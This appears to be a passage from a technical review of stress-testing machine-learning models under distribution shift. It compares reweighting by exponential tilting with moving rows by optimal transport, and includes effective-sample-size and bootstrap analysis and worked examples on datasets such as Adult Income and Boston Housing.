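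The same problem affects their results for handwritten digits. They treated each pixel's brightness as a feature and compared how often a neural network predicted each digit at τ = 1 and at τ = −1. For pixels at the edges of the images, the frequencies were the same, and they concluded that these pixels have no impact on the predictions. But these pixels are blank in nearly every image. If a pixel is blank in more than 95% of the images, both values of τ have the same target, complete blankness, so the difference is zero however the network uses the pixel. If a pixel is blank in every image, no reweighting can stress it.

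According to Ethik AI's *Module ethik.cache_explainer*, the software turns every category into a yes/no column. By default, it stresses each column at 41 values of τ from −1 to 1, so impossible targets are common. The solver takes at most five Newton steps by default. If the weighted mean is still not close enough to the target, the software issues a warning and draws the point half-transparent, or leaves it blank in charts of two features.

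Newton's method can't reach the target in these cases. If the target is to raise the share of ones in X2 from 50% to 100%, each step after the first adds about 1 to ξ, and after five steps the share is 99.8%. The half-transparent point is then close to the limiting value, but an analyst who overlooks the warning would mistake it for an ordinary stress. For yes/no features, choosing target shares directly is simpler than using τ. For example, the targets could be 5% or 10% for an event that now affects 3% of applicants.

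### How many rows are left

Even a target that the weights can reach may be too far from the original mean to give a reliable result. When a few rows have very large weights, the aggregate depends mostly on those rows. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted rows that would give about the same precision:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

n_eff is n when all rows have equal weight, and k when k rows share all the weight equally. The stress that raises the mean of X1 to 1.5 uses weights of 0.417, 0.833 and 1.667. Their squares add up to 131.9 over the 100 rows, so n_eff is 10,000 / 131.9 = 75.8, about a quarter less than with equal weights.

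For a normally distributed feature, shifting the mean by d standard deviations leaves a fraction exp(−d²) of the rows. The 95% quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so moving the mean there leaves exp(−2.71), or 6.7%, of the rows. The table below applies this to 6,400 rows, the size of the income test set that Bachoc and colleagues used. Its last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for an error rate of 10%.

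| τ | Shift in standard deviations | KL divergence | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,400 | ±0.7 points |
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 5,400 | ±0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 3,250 | ±1.0 points |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 1,400 | ±1.6 points |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.35 | 430 | ±2.8 points |

The loss is small at first and then accelerates. At τ = 1, half of the weight falls on the top 5% of rows. Ethik AI describes a similar case for age, where lowering the mean from 38.5 to 25 puts half of the weight on 14% of the people. At τ = −1, where the mean age is 19, the model's accuracy is 99.6%. This accuracy comes almost entirely from very young people, nearly all of whom earn less than $50,000, so it doesn't show that the model is good.

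The effective sample size is unreliable when it is small. For a normal feature at τ = 1, about half of the sum of squared weights should come from rows more than 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, and a test set of 6,400 rows contains about three of them. If the test set happens to contain none, the formula overestimates the effective sample size, and the analyst cannot tell from the weights.

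The shape of the distribution matters too. The next table compares three shapes at τ = 1.

| Distribution of the feature | Shift in standard deviations | KL divergence | Fraction of rows left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.64 | 1.35 | 6.7% |
| Uniform | 1.56 | 2.00 | 10% |
| Exponential | 2.00 | 0.90 | falls towards 0 as the test set grows |

An exponential distribution has many small values and a long tail of large ones, as waiting times often do. Once tilting has more than doubled its mean (just above τ = 0.5), the average squared weight in the population is infinite. Every new test set then contains a few rows from the far tail that outweigh many of the others, and collecting more data helps much less than usual. KL divergence doesn't reveal this problem, because it is lowest for the exponential feature and gives only an upper limit on the effective sample size, n × exp(−KL). For skewed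 features such as income, the analyst should therefore check the effective sample size at every point of the curve. Taking the logarithm of the feature before stressing it often helps, though the stress then applies to the average logarithm of income, not average income.

### Error bars

The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it gives the same answer for every aggregate. The bootstrap gives an interval for the particular aggregate, by imitating the variation between test sets:

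1. Fix the target mean t, for instance an average age of 45.
2. Draw n rows from the test set with replacement, and keep each row's prediction and label with it.
3. Solve for ξ again on these rows and compute the new weights.
4. Compute the aggregate with the new weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results.

Step 3 is necessary because the feature's mean differs between resamples. With the old weights, the resamples would miss the target by varying amounts, and the interval would include that variation. In the 100-row table, solving again reduces the standard error of the class-1 share at a mean of 1.5 from about 5.3 to 5.1 percentage points. The target should stay fixed, because fixing τ and recalculating the quantiles each time would make every resample describe a slightly different stress.

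To test whether a stress changes an aggregate, the analyst should compute the change within each resample. In the table, the error rate rises by 5.3 points, from 18% (standard error about 3.8 points) to 23.3% (about 5.0 points). Both rates come from the same rows and tend to be too high or too low together, so the standard error of the difference is only about 2.4 points. The rise is 2.2 standard errors, which is fairly good evidence that it is real. If the rates came from separate test sets, the standard error of the difference would be 6.3 points and the rise could easily be chance.

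Small stresses can also leave the ranking of features unclear. In the flood study by Lemaître and colleagues, only about 86 of 100,000 simulations ended in a flood. The intervals for the two most influential inputs were clearly separate from those for the other two only when the shift exceeded about 0.3 standard deviations.

At extreme targets, some resamples may contain no row beyond the target, and then no weights can reach it. A row that occurs once in the test set is missing from about 37% of resamples. The analyst should count these failures, because frequent ones mean the estimate depends on a handful of rows. Ethik AI's software avoids them by adding the smallest and largest values back to each subsample, but this puts the same heavily weighted rows into every subsample and makes the interval too narrow.

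The software draws intervals only if the user requests them. In its documented example with 10 subsamples, the average predicted chance of a high income at a mean age of 45 is 27.3%, with an interval from 27.1% to 27.5%. This interval is too narrow because the subsamples overlap, as explained earlier, and 10 subsamples are too few to estimate 5% and 95% quantiles.

### Why an average converges faster than the distribution

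The slow published rate, n^(−1/(p+2)), applies to the whole reweighted distribution, not to a single aggregate. For the income data, with 14 features and 6,400 rows, this factor is 0.58, while the factor for an ordinary average, n^(−1/2), is 0.0125.

The test set is close to the whole population in Wasserstein distance only if it has a row near every place where the population has some mass. With 14 features plus the prediction and the label, the space has 16 dimensions, and even a large sample leaves wide gaps. With n rows, the typical gap shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/16). The original test set has the same gaps, so reweighting doesn't cause them.

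An error rate doesn't require the gaps to be small, because it is a single average of a score between 0 and 1, and rows over-represented by chance in one region offset those missing in another. Lemaître and colleagues prove that a reweighted failure probability approaches its true value at the usual rate for an average, whatever the number of inputs. Their proof requires that the new distribution put no mass where the old one had none, and that the average squared weight be finite. The second condition means that the effective sample size grows in proportion to n, and this fails for the exponential feature above τ = 0.5.

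Their result treats the weights as known, while an analyst with a test set has to estimate ξ. Estimating it adds some sampling error but doesn't change the rate, as long as the target is well inside the feature's range. Gauchy and colleagues prove a similar result for quantiles of the output. They recommend using the bootstrap to measure the error in practice, because their formula for the error contains the quantities the analyst is trying to estimate.

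The Wasserstein result wouldn't guarantee similar error rates even if its rate were fast. An error score jumps from 0 to 1 at the model's decision boundary, so two distributions can be very close in Wasserstein distance and still have different error rates.

### When to stop

A workable rule is to increase the stress in small steps and end the curve at the last point that meets all of these conditions:

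- The target lies strictly between the feature's minimum and maximum, and the mean has moved in the intended direction.
- The effective sample size is at least 400 rows, which gives a margin of about 3 points on an error rate of 10%. A lender that needs a margin of 1 point should require about 3,500.
- The effective sample size is at least a fifth of the test set. Below that, it depends on too few rows to be trustworthy.
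- Nearly all bootstrap resamples, say 99%, can reach the target.

The thresholds are matters of judgement. For a normally distributed feature and 6,400 rows, they allow a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations, or τ = 0.77. For a skewed feature, the curve must often end sooner on the long-tail side.

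## Reading the response: curves, slopes and single scores

The height of a response curve is the value of the aggregate once the feature has a given mean. The slope is the change in the aggregate for each unit by which the mean rises, and the bend is the change in that slope along the curve. Stressing X1 in the 100-row table gives these values, with slopes in percentage points per unit of X1:

| Mean of X1 | Class-1 share | Slope | Error rate | Slope |
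|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 25 | 13.3% | 8.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 25 | 18% | 10 |
| 1.5 | 62.5% | 25 | 23.3% | 11.4 |

A lender that can tolerate an error rate of 20% needs the height of the error curve, which reaches 20% when the mean of X1 is about 1.2. The slope shows how quickly the error rate approaches that limit as the mean rises. The class-1 curve is straight because the share rises by 25 points at each step of X1. The error curve bends upward because errors are equally common at X1 = 0 and X1 = 1 but three times as common at X1 = 2.

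### The slope at zero stress

The slope has a simple formula. Let g_i be the quantity that the aggregate averages, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. Under exponential tilting, the aggregate A and the feature's mean t both depend on ξ:

A = Σ g_i exp(ξx_i) / Σ exp(ξx_i),

t = Σ x_i exp(ξx_i) / Σ exp(ξx_i).

By the quotient rule, the derivative of A with respect to ξ is the weighted average of g_i x_i minus the product of the weighted averages of g_i and x_i. This is the weighted covariance of x and g. The derivative of t is the same expression with x in place of g, which is the weighted variance of x. Sergienko and colleagues give the special case at ξ = 0, where the first two derivatives of log Z are the feature's ordinary mean and variance. Dividing the derivative of A by the derivative of t gives

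dA/dt = Cov(x, g) / Var(x).

At zero stress every weight is 1, so the slope is the ordinary covariance divided by the ordinary variance. For the class-1 share in the table, that is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. For the error rate, the average of X1 times the error score is 0.26, because there are 2 errors at X1 = 1 and 12 at X1 = 2. Subtracting the product of the means, 1 × 0.18, leaves a covariance of 0.08, so the slope is 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10. At a mean of 1.5, this slope gives an estimated error rate of 18% + 0.5 × 10 points = 23.0%, compared with an exact value of 23.3%.

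The same formula gives the slope of the least-squares line through a scatter plot of g against x. The lender can therefore use one-feature regressions to find the slope of every curve at zero stress, without solving for ξ. Tilting is worth doing only for larger stresses, where the curves' bend matters.

The bend at zero stress depends on what the straight line leaves unexplained. If r_i is the difference between g_i and the line's value for row i, and m is the feature's mean, the second derivative is

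d²A/dt² = [(1/n) Σ (x_i − m)² r_i] / Var(x)².

It is positive when the line underestimates g in rows far from the mean. For the error rate in the table, it is 0.016 / 0.64 = 0.025. Including it raises the forecast at a mean of 1.5 by 0.3 points, to 23.3%. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) develops a similar two-term approximation for a broader class of shifts, in which a variable's conditional distribution given other variables can change. It also bounds the approximation error, which shrinks as the shift gets smaller.

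A feature can affect the error rate even when its slope is zero. If a model makes most of its errors at both ends of the feature's range, either raising or lowering the feature's mean can increase the error rate, and the curve is flat only at its lowest point. An analyst who measures the slope there and ranks features by its size alone would put this one last.

### The perturbed-law index

Engineers often want a single number for each input. Lemaître and colleagues compare the failure probability P under the original distributions with the probability P_iδ after a shift of size δ in input i. Their index, as printed, is

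S_iδ = [P_iδ/P − 1] 1{P_iδ ≥ P} + [1 − P/P_iδ] 1{P_iδ < P}.

The index is 0 if nothing changes, 1 if the failure probability doubles and −1 if it halves. Using the error rate instead of the failure probability, raising the mean of X1 to 1.5 gives an index of 0.30, and lowering it to 0.5 gives −0.35. A positive value means that the structure may be less safe than the engineers calculated if they have misjudged that input, so they should study it more closely. A negative value means that their original estimate overstates the failure probability for that shift.

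Readers who compare published values have to check which formula produced them. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (Iooss and Le Gratiet, 2017) presents the same index but divides by the larger of the two probabilities instead of the smaller. Doubling the probability then gives a score of 0.5 instead of 1, and all scores lie between −1 and 1.

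The engineers don't need to run their simulation again. If G is the simulation's output, with negative values meaning failure, and x_i^n is the value of input i in run n, the estimate from N stored runs is

P_iδ ≈ (1/N) Σ 1{G(x^n) < 0} f_iδ(x_i^n) / f_i(x_i^n).

The ratio of the new density f_iδ to the old density f_i replaces the weights w_i. Lemaître and colleagues call this "reverse" importance sampling because ordinary importance sampling would draw new runs from a more useful distribution. The reverse method requires independent inputs with known densities. They also derive a confidence interval for the index that accounts for both probabilities coming from the same runs.

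They tested the index against *Sobol' indices*, the standard measure of an input's influence on a simulation. A first-order Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that an input explains on its own. A total index also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. Here the output was either failure or no failure.

The first test used a system whose failure probability can be calculated directly. It fails when X1 − 6X2 + 4X3 exceeds 16, where the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and a fourth input, X4, has no effect. The failure probability is 1.4%. Shifting the mean of one input by one standard deviation multiplies that probability by 6.1 if X2 is lowered, by 3.6 if X3 is raised and by only 1.4 if X1 is raised. The estimated indices had the right signs and the right order, although the intervals for X1 and X4 overlapped until the shift exceeded 0.6 standard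 deviations. The total Sobol' indices (0.20, 0.94, 0.73 and 0 for X1 to X4) gave the same order but did not show the direction of each effect.

In the second test, based on the Ishigami function, the inputs interact strongly and follow uniform distributions from −π to π. Failures occurred in 614 of 100,000 runs, all at negative values of X1. The total Sobol' indices were 0.82, 0.68 and 0.93, which shows that all three inputs matter but hardly separates them. The perturbed-law indices were more informative, showing that moving the mean of X3 from 0 to either −3 or 3 made failure more than ten times as likely. The curve for X3 is therefore U-shaped, with a slope of zero at the original mean. For X1, moderate decreases in the mean raised the failure probability, while large decreases and all increases lowered it, so no single index value could summarise its effect. At a mean of 3, the index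 for X1 was about −700 billion, which means only that the weighted failure probability was practically zero.

In the flood study, the total Sobol' indices showed that the flow rate and the river-bed friction coefficient were both highly influential. The perturbed-law indices also showed this, along with the direction of each effect. A higher flow rate makes floods more likely, while a higher friction coefficient, which means a smoother bed in this model, makes them less likely. The effects of the two water-bed levels were too small to tell apart. *FORM*, an engineering method that requires less computation because it replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat surface, ranked friction far above flow. But FORM had failed on the Ishigami function, where it estimated the failure probability at 54% instead of 0.6%.

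The perturbed-law index shows whether a shift in an input's distribution raises or lowers the failure probability, and it reuses the 100,000 runs that produced the original estimate. The Sobol' indices needed 500,000 or 600,000 runs for each estimate in the first two tests, but they measure something different. They show how much of the variation in failures each input accounts for when its distribution is correct.

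A perturbed-law index near zero shows only that the tested changes in the input's distribution have little effect. Iooss and Le Gratiet point out that it doesn't justify fixing the input at one value. They applied the index to inspections of steam generator tubes in nuclear plants, where the aggregate is the probability that an electrical probe detects a flaw. From 100 simulations they built a fast approximation of the simulator and computed the index separately for each flaw size. Two of the five inputs, the height of one flaw and the length of a gap beside the other, had strong effects, mostly on the detection of small flaws, a pattern that an average over all flaw sizes would have hidden.

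### The same index for quantiles

A safety limit often applies to an extreme value instead of a probability. Sueur, Iooss and Delage (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis Using Perturbed-Law Based Indices for Quantiles*, therefore replaced the two failure probabilities in the index with two quantiles of the output. If y_n is the output of run n and L_n is its density ratio, the weighted share of runs with outputs up to t is

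F(t) = Σ L_n 1{y_n ≤ t} / Σ L_n,

and the stressed 95% quantile is the smallest t for which F(t) reaches 0.95. Dividing by the sum of the ratios ensures that the shares add up to 1. A lender could use the same formula for the 95% quantile of its predicted losses.

For their industrial case, Sueur and colleagues simulated a component in the hydraulic system of a power plant. A sudden change in operating conditions can briefly heat the component, and too high a peak temperature could weaken it. The simulation had nine uncertain physical constants, and experts could give only a lower and an upper bound for each. The team therefore used uniform distributions and asked how much that choice mattered. From 1,000 runs, they computed the 95% quantile of the peak temperature for shifts of up to one standard deviation in each constant's mean.

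The quantile rose with the means of four inputs and fell with the means of the other five. Input 3 had the largest effect, and lowering its mean raised the quantile by up to 4%. Sueur and colleagues write that this maximum occurred at a shift of 10% of the standard deviation. That is probably a slip, because they also describe all the curves as monotonic, and a monotonic curve is highest at one end of the range. They computed their intervals by leaving out one run at a time, which is unreliable for quantiles, so the large effect of input 3 is more credible than the ranking of the other inputs. Gauchy and colleagues later used the quantile index in their reactor study, but searched over changes in spread as well as in the mean.

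### What the curves showed on simulated and real data

Bachoc and colleagues kept the whole curve instead of a single index. They tested this approach on a simulated problem with a known answer, then applied it to several real datasets where the answer is unknown.

The simulation had a million rows and five independent, normally distributed features. The labels followed a logistic model with coefficients of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, where each feature moves the log-odds of label 1 in proportion to its coefficient. The curves recovered the signs and order of the coefficients, as expected. In theory, moving a feature's mean to its 95% quantile raises the share of ones from 50% to about 84% for a coefficient of 4 and to 69% for a coefficient of 2, and doesn't change it for a coefficient of 0.

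This is an easy test. The features are independent and have the same spread, so a plain correlation with the label would rank them just as well. Bachoc and colleagues also used the simulated labels in place of a model's predictions, so the result shows that reweighting recovers a simple pattern in data but doesn't test whether the method can explain a trained model. Their simulation with correlated inputs raises different problems and comes up later.

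If a model is accurate, its predictions are right for most rows at every value of a feature, so the curve for its predictions stays close to the curve for the labels. Two accurate models will therefore have similar curves even if they use different features, which is a difficulty in all the real applications. Plotting both curves shows how the predictions differ from the labels. In the 100-row table, raising the mean of X1 from 1 to 1.5 raises the share of rows with label 1 from 50% to 60%, but raises the predicted share to 62.5%. The slopes are 0.20 for the labels and 0.25 for the predictions, so the model exaggerates the difference between low and high values of X1.

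#### Adult Income

The Adult Income dataset, used in earlier examples, has about 32,000 income records. Bachoc and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees) on 80% of the rows. They then stressed five numeric features in the 6,400 test rows, each at 21 levels.

For all three models, raising the average education level, capital gain or capital loss increased the share of predicted high incomes. A capital loss is money lost on selling an asset, so this feature mainly identifies people who own investments. Bachoc and colleagues instead explain its effect by suggesting that rich people can easily take on debt. The curve for age was steep below the mean because the model predicts few high incomes among the youngest adults. Bachoc and colleagues read this as young people earning more over time, but the data come from people of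 different ages, not from the same people throughout their careers.

The error rate rose most when they raised education or weekly working hours, again for all three models. Their explanation for working hours is that most people with high incomes work long hours, but many people who work long hours don't have high incomes. How evenly people are split between the two income classes probably matters too. Nearly everyone with little education or few working hours earns less than $50,000, so a model will rarely be wrong about them. The split is much more even among the highly educated, so the same model will make more mistakes. That the three models agree supports this explanation, because it suggests that the difficulty lies in the data.

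Bachoc and colleagues also stressed education and working hours together with an XGBoost model. Education had the larger effect. The share of predicted high incomes fell slightly once average hours exceeded 52 a week, but only at the highest education levels. They drew no confidence intervals, and stressing two features this far at once leaves few effective rows, so the small decline could be chance. The next section describes a 2026 comparison on the same dataset that moves the rows instead of reweighting them.

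#### Boston Housing

The Boston Housing dataset covers 506 districts with 13 features, and its target is the typical house price in thousands of dollars. The dataset has since fallen out of favour, partly because one of its features is based on the share of Black residents. Bachoc and colleagues trained a random forest on it and summarised each curve by two numbers, the changes in mean predicted price from τ = −0.5 to 0 and from τ = 0 to 0.5.

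In the upper half, the largest increases were 6.80 for the average number of rooms (rm), 4.60 for the share of land zoned for large plots (zn) and 2.74 for bordering the Charles River (chas). The largest decrease was 5.26, for the percentage of "lower status" residents (lstat). In the lower half, the increase for rm was 3.0 and the decrease for lstat was 5.1.

They conclude from the two scores for rm that additional rooms matter much more in large houses. For lstat, the nearly equal scores suggest a straight line. But the stress level τ covers different distances on the two sides of the mean. Dividing each score by the distance, with quantiles from the full dataset, changes the picture:

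| Feature | Score, lower half | Score, upper half | Per unit, lower half | Per unit, upper half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rm | 3.0 | 6.80 | about $6,200 per room | about $10,400 per room |
| lstat | −5.1 | −5.26 | about −$1,100 per point | about −$700 per point |

The curve for rm still bends upward, but less sharply than the scores suggest. The curve for lstat is steeper in the lower half, where an additional percentage point lowers the average prediction about 50% more than in the upper half.

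Only 35 of the 506 districts (7%) border the river, and τ = 0.5 raises that share to about 53%. For a yes/no feature, the response curve is a straight line, so the river's score of 2.74 is the change in the share, 0.465, times the difference in average predicted price between the two groups. That difference is about $5,900, and an analyst could have reported it directly. It also depends on the 35 river districts, which have more than half of the weight at τ = 0.5.

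Scores of this kind are convenient when there are too many curves for one chart. Bachoc and colleagues are right that they contain more information than the forest's built-in importance scores, which have no direction. The built-in scores also put lstat and rm far ahead, but they put distance to employment centres, crime and air pollution next, and none of these is among the top three increases or decreases in the upper half. The two kinds of score measure different things, so the disagreement doesn't count against either method.

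#### Iris, handwritten digits and faces

In the Iris dataset, which has 150 flowers of three species, the share of *setosa* changes more steeply with petal length than with sepal width. By the slope formula, applied to the true species, raising the mean petal length by a tenth of a standard deviation lowers the share by about 4.3 percentage points, while raising the mean sepal width by the same fraction increases it by about 2.8 points. Petal length alone also separates *setosa* perfectly from the other two species. Bachoc and colleagues, however, found that sepal width is the main feature separating *setosa* from the others. Sepal width probably stood out on their chart because it is the only one of the four measurements that is largest in *setosa*, so its curve has the opposite sign to the others.

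For the handwritten digits, they compared predictions at τ = 1 and τ = −1 for each of the 784 pixels, using 10,000 test images. The model was a convolutional neural network, a standard type for images, and they had trained it on 60,000 others. A value of 0.15 for a pixel and a digit means the network predicts that digit 15 percentage points more often when the pixel's average brightness is high than when it is low. They drew one map of these values for each digit and concluded that the network recognises a 6 mainly by its lower part and a 9 by the link between the loop and the stroke below it.

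This took 9 seconds, compared with 7 hours for LIME and 10 for SHAP. Bachoc and colleagues also found the averaged LIME and SHAP maps harder to read. But the network was right on more than 99% of the test images, so the faster method would give almost the same maps if the true digits replaced the network's predictions. Its maps mostly describe how people write digits. LIME and SHAP answer a different question by running the network on altered images, which takes much longer but can reveal something about the network itself.

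The face network was less accurate, so its maps may be more informative. Bachoc and colleagues trained it to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity as attractive, and it was right for 86% of women and 78% of men in the test images. They computed separate maps for women and men from about 200,000 images in about three minutes. They concluded that the network relies more on hair for men and more on the outline of the face for women. The maps show only that its predictions vary with brightness in those areas. Because the maps also include the training images, on which the network was more than 90% accurate, they resemble maps of the human labels more closely than maps from the test images alone would.

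### When an error curve is a forecast

The lender wants to use its curve to predict the error rate among future applicants. For any population, the error rate is

Σ over x of (share of rows with value x) × (error rate among rows with value x).

Reweighting changes the share of people at each value of the stressed feature but keeps the error rate at each value. The curve is therefore a valid forecast if the shares shift as the weights assume and, among people with the same value, the other features and the labels keep their distribution. To forecast approvals, the lender can drop the requirement about labels, because a fixed model's predictions don't depend on them.

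Suppose the mean of X1 rises to 1.5 exactly as the tilted weights assume. The forecast is an approval share of 62.5% and an error rate of 23.3%. But suppose the additional older applicants are people who couldn't afford to buy earlier, so only half of the applicants with X1 = 2 have a large deposit, instead of three quarters. The approval share then falls to 45.8%, instead of rising as forecast, and the error rate rises to 27.8%, even if the error rate for each combination of age and deposit stays the same.

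When the condition holds, reweighting can forecast well. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (*Entropic Projection Alignment*, 2026) use the same exponential weights to estimate a model's error in a new population whose features are known but whose labels are not. They created 292 shifts in three datasets, including Adult Income, by splitting the rows on one feature and putting most of one part into the new population. This leaves the distribution of everything else, given that feature, roughly unchanged. Their estimates were off by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on average, depending on how much the true error had changed. When they also changed the proportions of the labels, the estimates were off by 3 to 6 points on average.

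They divided each feature and the model's prediction into ten ranges and matched the share of rows in every range, rather than only the means, because two populations can have the same mean and still be very different. For example, a population split evenly between −1 and 1 and one split evenly between −2 and 2 both have a mean of 0. A model that errs only above 1.5 makes no errors in the first population and is wrong about half of the second. A rival method matched only the means of all the features. On the harmful one-feature shifts, its estimates were off from the true error by 11 to 16 points, and it detected fewer than 1% of those shifts. Its weights also didn't follow the exponential rule, so matching only the means may not be the only cause of its failure.

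The relation between a feature and the label can also change when nothing about the people has changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, customers became less active. In another, a fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for a random half of them. Both lower average recorded activity, but customers wrongly recorded as having zero activity are much less likely to leave than customers who have stopped listening.

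Leest and colleagues estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted departures that are real with the share of real departures that the model finds. They compared reweighting on all the features with two other methods. One assumes that the score hasn't changed. The other, based on optimal transport, pairs new rows with old ones and keeps the old labels. The figures are average errors over 30 trials.

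| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recorded activity only | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

After the pipeline fault, reweighting was worse than no correction. The analyst can't tell from the feature's distribution which case applies, so they have to find out what caused the change, for example by checking whether the pipeline still works.

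Forecasts over time are especially risky, such as when a lender applies its curve to next year's applicants. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) examined about 1.6 million US census records from 2014 to 2018. Differences between states looked mostly like changes in the features. Changes within a state over the years looked more like *label shift*, in which the shares of the labels change but the distribution of features within each label stays the same. Under label shift, people with the same features generally have different chances of each outcome than before, so the condition fails.

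The lender can check the condition once outcomes arrive. In the deposit example, the error rate rises from 18% to 27.8%. The change in the age mix explains 5.3 points of the rise, as the curve predicted, and the remaining 4.4 points come from changes among applicants of the same age. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) similarly separates changes in the features from changes in the labels given the features, and uses the split to choose a remedy. If the mix of features explains most of the rise, reweighting the existing data may be enough. If the labels given the features have changed, the lender may need to collect new data or find a feature the model is missing.

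## Moving the rows instead of reweighting them

If the oldest borrower in the lender's test set is 70, reweighting the set can't show how the model treats a 75-year-old. Some changes also affect every case instead of the mix of cases. If inflation raises all incomes by 10%, next year's applicants may be much like this year's except for their higher incomes. To study this change, the analyst can raise every income in the test set by 10% and run the model again.

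### The smallest move that reaches a new mean

An analyst could raise the mean of X1 from 1 to 1.5 by editing the rows in many ways. Monteiro and Loubes choose the edit with the smallest Wasserstein distance from the original test set, where the penalty for moving a row is the squared distance between its old and new positions. Let Q be the original distribution, Φ a quantity that the analyst can compute from a row's features, and t the target average. The problem is then to

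minimise W₂²(P, Q) over all distributions P in which Φ has average t.

They prove that the analyst can solve this one row at a time. A row with features y moves to

T_λ(y) = the x that minimises ‖x − y‖² − λΦ(x).

The first term penalizes moving the row, and the second rewards raising Φ. The number λ (lambda) is the same for every row, and the analyst adjusts it until the average of Φ over the moved rows equals t, much as ξ sets the mean in exponential tilting.

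To stress one feature's mean, the analyst sets Φ to that feature. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the feature rises by λ/2 in every row and that the other features don't change. The analyst therefore adds the target mean minus the current mean to every value in that feature's column.

Moving every row by the same amount gives the smallest penalty. The average squared move equals the square of the average move plus the variance of the moves. The target fixes the average move, so the total is smallest when the variance is zero. If the penalty were the plain distance instead of its square, raising half of the rows by 1 would give the same penalty as raising all of them by 0.5.

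In the table, a target mean of 1.5 gives λ = 1, so X1 takes the values 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the average squared move is 0.25. Tilting to the same mean gives an average squared move of at least 0.63, while the shifted rows have infinite KL divergence from the original rows. Each method therefore gives the closest distribution only by its own measure.

The model doesn't use X1, so adding 0.5 to it changes no prediction. The class-1 share stays at 50%, whereas reweighting raised it to 62.5%. The lender should expect 62.5% if its additional older applicants have deposits like those of today's older applicants, and 50% if they are people who would once have applied at a younger age, with the same deposits. The share can also lie outside this range, as in the earlier example where older applicants had fewer large deposits and the approval share fell to 45.8%.

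Including both the feature and its square in Φ stretches the column around its mean. For instance, raising the variance of X1 from 0.8 to 0.9 while keeping its mean at 1 moves the three values to −0.06, 1 and 2.06. When the minimisation has no exact formula, Monteiro and Loubes suggest solving it for each row by gradient descent.

Every moved row has the same weight, so the effective sample size stays at n however large the stress is. This is convenient, but it also removes a warning, because the error bars can stay narrow even when most rows have values absent from the model's training data.

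Monteiro and Loubes give the amount of computation as the number of rows times the number of stressed features. This includes shifting the rows but not computing the model's new predictions.

### The missing labels

A label records what happened in the original case. After the analyst adds ten years to a borrower's age, nobody knows whether the older borrower would have repaid. Monteiro and Loubes conclude that they can't compute an error rate for moved rows, so they report the share of rows assigned to class 1 for classifiers, and the mean and variance of the predictions for models that output a number.

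As a substitute for the error rate, they compute the share of unchanged predictions. If x_i* is the moved version of row x_i, this is

(1/n) Σ 1{f(x_i*) = f(x_i)}.

On Adult Income, stressing age or years of education (Education-Num) changed nearly 10% of the predictions. Monteiro and Loubes also stressed the brightness of images in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. To reach a target average brightness, they added the same amount to every pixel, then clipped the results to the permitted range. Brightening the images changed almost 20% of the predicted labels.

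The share of unchanged predictions can reveal effects that cancel out in a class share. In the earlier two-coin example, turning over one coin in every row changes every prediction but leaves the class-1 share at 50%. A changed prediction also proves that the model uses the feature, because nothing else in the row has changed. Unchanged predictions don't prove that the model ignores the feature. If a model approves everyone with X1 above 1.2, adding 0.1 to X1 changes no predictions, while adding 0.5 raises the approval share from 40% to 60%.

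A changed prediction may introduce an error or correct one, so this measure can't replace the error rate. But if the labels stay the same, it limits how far the error rate can move, because a right answer can become wrong, or a wrong one right, only if the prediction changes. If 10% of predictions change, the error rate rises or falls by at most 10 percentage points.

Whether the labels stay the same depends on the change. A brighter picture of a shirt still shows a shirt, so Monteiro and Loubes could have kept the labels in their brightness experiment and computed the error rate. Labels also stay the same when only the way a feature is recorded changes. Leest and colleagues rely on this to test models already in service. They reconstruct the affected features as the new data pipeline would have recorded them, run the model on the reconstructed rows and score its predictions against the original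 labels. If the mix of customers has also changed, they weight those rows to match the new mix, subject to the same conditions as any forecast by reweighting.

Keeping the labels is much riskier when the feature could affect the outcome. Suppose the lender changes X2 from 0 to 1 in 10 randomly chosen rows, which raises the share of applicants with a large deposit from 50% to 60%. With the old labels, the error rate rises from 18% to 24.4% on average, because most of these applicants had label 0 and the model now approves them. But that figure assumes a larger deposit doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. Reweighting to the same share leaves the error rate at 18%, since it uses the outcomes of people who really had large deposits.

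### Adult Income and Boston Housing, with moved rows

Monteiro and Loubes ran their main experiment on the full Adult Income dataset of 48,842 people, with the features coded as 37 columns. They trained four models on 80% of the rows: gradient boosting, a single decision tree, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes. They then shifted features in the remaining rows at 21 stress levels, on the same τ scale as before.

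The share of predicted high incomes rose with education, and with age until the average age was close to 50. For naive Bayes, capital gain had the most influence. The method may explain much of that result, because more than 90% of people in this dataset report no capital gain. An upward shift gives them all the same gain and leaves nobody with zero, which is unlike any real population.

Monteiro and Loubes also compared their curves with those from reweighting. Both methods show predicted high incomes becoming more common as education rises and as the average age increases from its lowest levels. Only moving the rows shows a peak in middle age. In *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, another version of their paper on reweighting, Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) report instead that the effect of age levels off above τ = 0.25. They equate this with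 an age of 34, but the mean is already about 38.5 at τ = 0, and the correct figure is about 45.

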